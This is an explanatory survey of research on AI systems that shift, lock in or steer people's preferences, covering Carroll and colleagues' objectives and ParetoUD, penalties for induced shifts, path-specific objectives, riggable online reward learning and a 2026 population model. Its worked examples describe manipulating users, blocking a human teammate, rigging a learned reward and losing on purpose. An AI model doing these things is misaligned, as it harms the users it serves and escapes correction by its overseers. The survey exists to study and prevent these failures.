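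An AI system can fail to notice that a person has changed, but it can also work to prevent or reverse a change. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, and he later returns by chance to his natural state, in which he wants to see no conspiracy theories. The initial reward objective still scores every step by his old preferences, so the best policy shows him more conspiracy theories and turns him back into a conspiracy theorist. Relearning his preferences every month may not help, because once he has changed back he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

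Another example in the paper uses a version of the video game Overcooked, in which a person and a robot put onions into pots and carry finished soups to a counter. The person at first enjoys only deliveries, but each onion they handle moves their preference halfway towards handling onions. Under initial reward, the robot has a reason to stop the person from picking up an onion, even when the team loses points as a result, because the person might come to prefer handling onions. Under real-time reward, it has a reason to block the plates until the person starts handling onions, because each soup needs three onions and only one delivery, so someone who likes onions has more to enjoy.

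People sometimes ask for lock-in. In the paper's opening example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that instruction and order fast food. The people who paid to keep limits on their phone use wanted similar help. But Alice chose what to hold herself to, whereas an AI system that optimizes initial reward holds people to everything they happened to want on the day their preferences were measured.

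### The reluctant poet

A system judged by a person's initial preferences won't necessarily try to preserve them. The case of Derek, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from Parfit, shows this. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing to pursue it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life.

Suppose that ambitious Derek gives 10 points to each step towards or within a poet's life, and 0 to each step of his present one. Once he is a poet, he gives each further step −10. (The −10 is from the paper and the other numbers are invented.) The totals over ten steps are as follows:

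| Judged by | Encourage him throughout | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| His initial preferences | 100 | 0 |
| His preferences at each step | −80 | 0 |

Initial reward therefore favours encouraging Derek for as long as possible, although this destroys the ambition that the objective was meant to serve. Natural shifts reward favours the same policy, because Derek would have stayed ambitious if the assistant had left him alone. Making the later steps more unpleasant can make the result arbitrarily bad as measured by real-time reward.

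In the paper's other example of this kind, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant that maximises initial reward makes him anxious about dehydration, so he aims for three and drinks two. His original self would rate this 0, a perfect score, while his anxious new self rates it −5.

Not everyone will agree that the assistant wrongs Derek, since some people would accept an unhappy life for the sake of good poems. Carroll and colleagues call their verdicts on these examples rough and expect some readers to object. The examples still show that a system optimizing initial reward can have an incentive to change people.

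### When only inaction passes

Constrained real-time reward handles the cases of Derek and Bob by forbidding any influence on a person's preferences, even as a side effect. Almost anything useful breaks this rule. The French tutor whose students come to love French films would have to stop teaching, and a music service could not play anyone a song they might grow to like.

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD as a way of allowing some influence. A policy π is unambiguously desirable (the "UD") if

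EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every preference state θ that the person could reach

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward over all steps as judged by θ throughout, and π_noop is inaction. In other words, no version of the person would rather the system had done nothing. Inaction always passes, since it is as good as itself. The second test, Pareto efficiency, rules out any policy that could be improved for one preference state without making it worse for another, as long as the improved policy also passes the first test.

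In Bob's case only inaction passes. With natural Bob's ratings of 10 for inaction and −100 for conspiracy theories, showing them at k of H steps gives a total of

10(H − k) − 100k = 10H − 110k

Inaction gives him 10H, so the policy fails unless k is zero. Even one conspiracy video in a thousand steps would make it fail, with 9,890 points against 10,000 for inaction. Bob the conspiracy theorist loses 200 points per step under inaction, but his loss has no effect because the objective rejects any policy that scores below inaction under any preference state, and never rejects inaction itself. The tired woman gets no nudges for the same reason.

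ParetoUD permits action when every version of the person dislikes the status quo. In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. The ratings below are invented to fit the description.

| | Stay stuck | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor while stuck | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 8 | 3 |
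| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 3 | 8 |

Both careers pass because they score higher than staying stuck in every row. Inaction fails the second test for the same reason. ParetoUD doesn't rank the two careers, but Carroll and colleagues suggest that a voting rule could share the gains fairly among a person's different selves.

A big advantage of ParetoUD is that it never compares points between preference states. If Taylor the cook multiplied every rating by ten, both careers would still pass. Real-time reward, by contrast, can favour a change that only makes someone rate things more generously.

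But the test covers every state that some policy could bring about, including states that nobody wants. Suppose the system could also talk Taylor into despising all work, and in that state Taylor would rate staying stuck at 6 and both careers at 0. Both careers would then fail the test, even if the system would never use this power. A more persuasive system can produce more preference states, so its policies have to pass the test in more of them. Excluding the states that only manipulation would produce would require someone to decide what counts as manipulation, which ParetoUD was meant to avoid.

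Carroll and colleagues accept that ParetoUD is often too cautious. When inaction is the only option that meets this criterion, they say developers should consider whether to build the system at all. They doubt that any single objective will suit every case, but they note that people help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat changing selves.

### Predicting and penalising changes

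The eight objectives assume developers know how a person's preferences will respond. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a three-step method for estimating that response before releasing a new recommender.

First, a neural network learns from logs of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. Given a person's history, it outputs a probability for each set of tastes the person might have next. An assumed choice model turns these tastes into predicted choices:

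P(choose x) ∝ (share of x in the list) × exp(β × value of x to the person)

When two items are equally common and β is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers train the network to predict the choices people made. It learns from the histories how tastes change, so nobody has to write down the rule.

Second, the network stands in for real people. The new recommender offers a list, the network predicts a choice, and that choice is added to the history used for the next prediction. Repeating this many times shows how people's tastes would probably shift under the new recommender.

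Third, the researchers use three sets of tastes to score the items people would choose: the tastes the recommender induced, the tastes people had at the start, and "natural" tastes. Ideally, natural tastes would be those of someone who could see all content and choose freely among it. No such person exists, so the researchers use the tastes people would develop with a recommender that picks at random. A recommender trained with the penalty maximises the sum of the three scores.

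To test the method, the researchers needed to know people's true tastes, so they simulated all the users. The simulated users chose their own tastes according to the theory by Bernheim and colleagues, moving towards tastes that would be easier to satisfy. The researchers also made users with certain tastes more predictable, which gave recommenders an incentive to move users towards those tastes. The table shows the average total scores.

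| Tastes used for scoring | Myopic, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Myopic, with penalty | Long horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induced | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender scored 7.49 by the tastes it had induced and −0.08 by the users' initial tastes. On engagement alone, it would have looked like the best of the four. With the penalty, it scored 5.28 and 6.21 respectively. The penalty therefore reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, but users received things they would have valued at the start. The myopic recommender also shifted tastes away from their starting point, though less strongly.

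The penalised recommender scored higher when judged by users' initial tastes than by their current ones, which suggests mild lock-in. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody should want a system that keeps tastes fixed, and describe the sum of three scores as a hedge between imperfect measures.

The figures in the table come from recommenders that trained directly on the simulated users. A company would want to train on the learned network instead, to avoid experimenting on its customers. The penalty still worked for recommenders trained this way, which scored 6.40 and −1.24 without it and 5.48 and 5.61 with it.

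The network was less reliable for estimating how harmful a recommender would be. It estimated that the unpenalised recommender would score 1.28 by initial tastes and 2.05 by natural ones, when the true scores were −0.08 and −1.09. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher, but a company that relied on its estimates would have greatly underestimated the harm done by the unpenalised one.

Real users would be harder to model. The method tolerated some errors in the assumed choice model, but it still infers tastes from choices alone. In the puzzle app, changed taste, satiation and learning all produced the same choices, so a network could predict every choice correctly and still misjudge what had changed. The natural baseline is also less neutral than it sounds, because a random recommender will show people mostly angry commentary if that is most of the platform's content.

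### Removing the reward for changing someone

Developers can stop the system from getting reward through changes in a person, rather than penalising the changes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) starts from the idea of "delicate state", a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example. It may even be wrong to rank such beliefs from better to worse, in which case developers can't simply reward the good ones.

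The method uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A system has an incentive to control a variable only if some path of arrows runs from its action, through that variable, to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues cut the arrows that lead from the action to the delicate state. The score of an action a is then

score(a) = U(a, Z_ā)

where U is the total reward, and Z_ā is the way the delicate state would develop if the system took a default action ā instead.

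Suppose a news app plans for two days. Careful reporting gets 6 clicks on either day. Angry commentary gets 5 today but gives the reader a taste for it, so it gets 9 tomorrow. An ordinary long-horizon system sends angry commentary on both days, for 14 clicks instead of 12. With careful reporting as the default action, the path-specific score for angry commentary today is its 5 clicks plus the 6 the app would get tomorrow if the reader had received careful reporting today. That total of 11 is less than 12, so the app sends careful reporting.

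But if angry commentary gets 7 clicks today, its score is 7 + 6 = 13, and the app sends it. The reader develops a taste for angry commentary, even though that change added nothing to the score. The method thus stops the app from changing the reader's tastes as a way to raise its score, but not from changing them as a side effect. It also doesn't undo these changes, because the next day's calculation starts from the reader's new tastes. The benefit of starting there is that the system has no reason to hold anyone to their old preferences.

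Whether the remaining influence matters depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, meaning that actions without a harmful aim are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but not if someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically and independently while influences pull them in many directions. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues reply that Farquhar and colleagues' own simulated recommender is evidence against this, and that many real settings do not appear stable. They also class the method with natural shifts reward, so it has the same problem with Derek. His ambition would survive if the assistant did nothing, so the path-specific score counts it in favour of pushing him.

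The score is also difficult to measure. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify it, because it concerns a reader who received angry commentary but whose tastes developed as if they hadn't, and no such reader exists. Developers would have to rely on a model of how tastes change, such as the one the 2022 method learns from logs.

### Learning that the system can't steer

A system that goes on learning what people want while it serves them can also gain by steering what it learns. In *Pitfalls*, a 2020 analysis of this problem, the running example is a child who asks a parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer as its reward function. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, assume that the child gets 10 points if its goal is to be a banker and only 1 if its goal is to be a doctor. They distinguish three situations:

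| What the child knows | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Name |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | None, since both answers reveal the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | The average result is the same, but the answers may differ | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | It decides the answer | Riggable |

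In the riggable case, the child asks its mother but learns nothing by doing so. It would still ask her if doing so lost it a point under both goals, because 9 is more than 1. Yet under either goal alone, asking the father would then have been better.

Keeping the average result fixed does not prevent manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to win with the colour it gets. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that its goal will be for the other side to win. The two goals are still equally likely, but the program will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

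The researchers also trained simple agents to walk around a small grid, collecting either money or a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would answer "doctor" if asked. Until the agent asked, it counted half of each reward, so it avoided its parents and went for the money. It earned 4.9 points by its own count but −0.1 by the correct reward. A company that suspects its customers regret using its product has a similar reason not to survey them.

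The remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened without the system. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise a reward that somebody will write down and put in an envelope in an hour. The agent could write the reward itself. If the instruction refers instead to the reward that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on, tampering with the envelope gains it nothing. In the grid, an agent with this kind of goal went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

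The puzzle app would score each puzzle by how much the user would enjoy it if she had never used the app. Sudoku and kakuro would both score 6, so the app would gain nothing by giving her a taste for either. It would still give her a taste for whichever puzzle it sends, because that puzzle becomes more appealing to her. Like the path-specific objective, this one removes the incentive to change her tastes without preventing the change.

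It can also leave the user with less enjoyment, because it doesn't count pleasure that she would discover only through the app. Suppose that she would never do a puzzle without the app. Word searches then stay at 8 and cryptic crosswords at 6, so over twenty mornings the app calculates 160 points from word searches and 120 from crosswords. It sends word searches, which she would enjoy at a total of 122, when crosswords would have brought her 139.

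Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so developers would have to define an uninfluenceable one precisely in advance. But people who expect to change have good reason to want to correct the system later.

### Who sets the baseline?

Most of these proposals use some notion of inaction: it appears in natural shifts reward, the constrained objective, ParetoUD, the natural tastes of the 2022 method and the default action of the path-specific method. Carroll and colleagues assume that an inaction policy exists, and advise more caution about influence where it is hard to define. The company that runs the system would probably define it, even though the choice affects how harmful its product looks. For example, a news app could take a feed of angry commentary as its default and then call its effect on readers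 natural.

An outside body could set the default instead, or require a platform to keep a random group of users on a plain chronological feed for comparison. That would work fairly well for one recommender among many influences. It would work less well when nearly everyone uses AI, because a woman whose assistant is switched off still has friends, colleagues and newspapers that use theirs. If every company includes those other systems in its baseline, counting their influence as natural, nobody is responsible for the combined effect. A baseline without any AI would avoid that problem, but it would become harder to estimate as fewer people live without AI.

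A population model from Google DeepMind indicates how large the difference might be. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give each person values V and an assistant that holds a model M of those values. E stands for the values that would suit current circumstances best. The values and the model change at the rates

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

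Here w is how quickly people learn from their surroundings, λ is how quickly the assistant updates its model, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards that model. Since the model lags behind the person, the assistant always pulls them towards who they used to be. It gains nothing by this and has no plan to influence anyone.

If circumstances change at a steady speed v, people end up behind them by

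v(α + λ) / (λw)

Without assistants the gap would be v/w, so assistants multiply it by 1 + α/λ. The paper sets both α and λ to 0.1 by default, which doubles the gap. If the assistant updated ten times as fast, it would widen the gap by only a tenth. This widening is a gradual version of the lock-in under initial reward, but frequent relearning does help here, because people in the model keep learning from their surroundings whatever their assistants do.

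In one extension, institutions and norms follow the population's average values at a rate κ, while outside events push them forward at speed v. The speed at which society changes is then

v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

If κ equals w, assistants slow society from half the speed of outside events to a third. This affects the baseline, because someone who gives up their assistant still lives among norms that everyone else's assistants have slowed. An experiment that took assistants away from a random tenth of people would miss this part of the effect, because the slower norms would affect both groups.

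Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people with assistants. After a sudden change in circumstances, people with strongly anchored assistants took longer to recover, and after an extreme change they stayed badly adapted for the rest of the run. They kept using the assistants throughout, because people in the model stop using an assistant when it disagrees with them, and these assistants agreed with their users while both were out of date.

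One remedy in the paper weakens the assistant's pull and speeds up its learning whenever a person's values are far from E. This worked in the simulation, where the program has access to E. A real assistant would have to estimate which values suit the times, and its builders would be making that judgement for everyone who used it.

The results are theoretical, and the model assumes that everybody has an assistant and that social change goes in the right direction. Tomašev and colleagues point out that social change can also go in the wrong direction. If a society were abandoning its protections for human rights, assistants that held people to their earlier values would benefit them.
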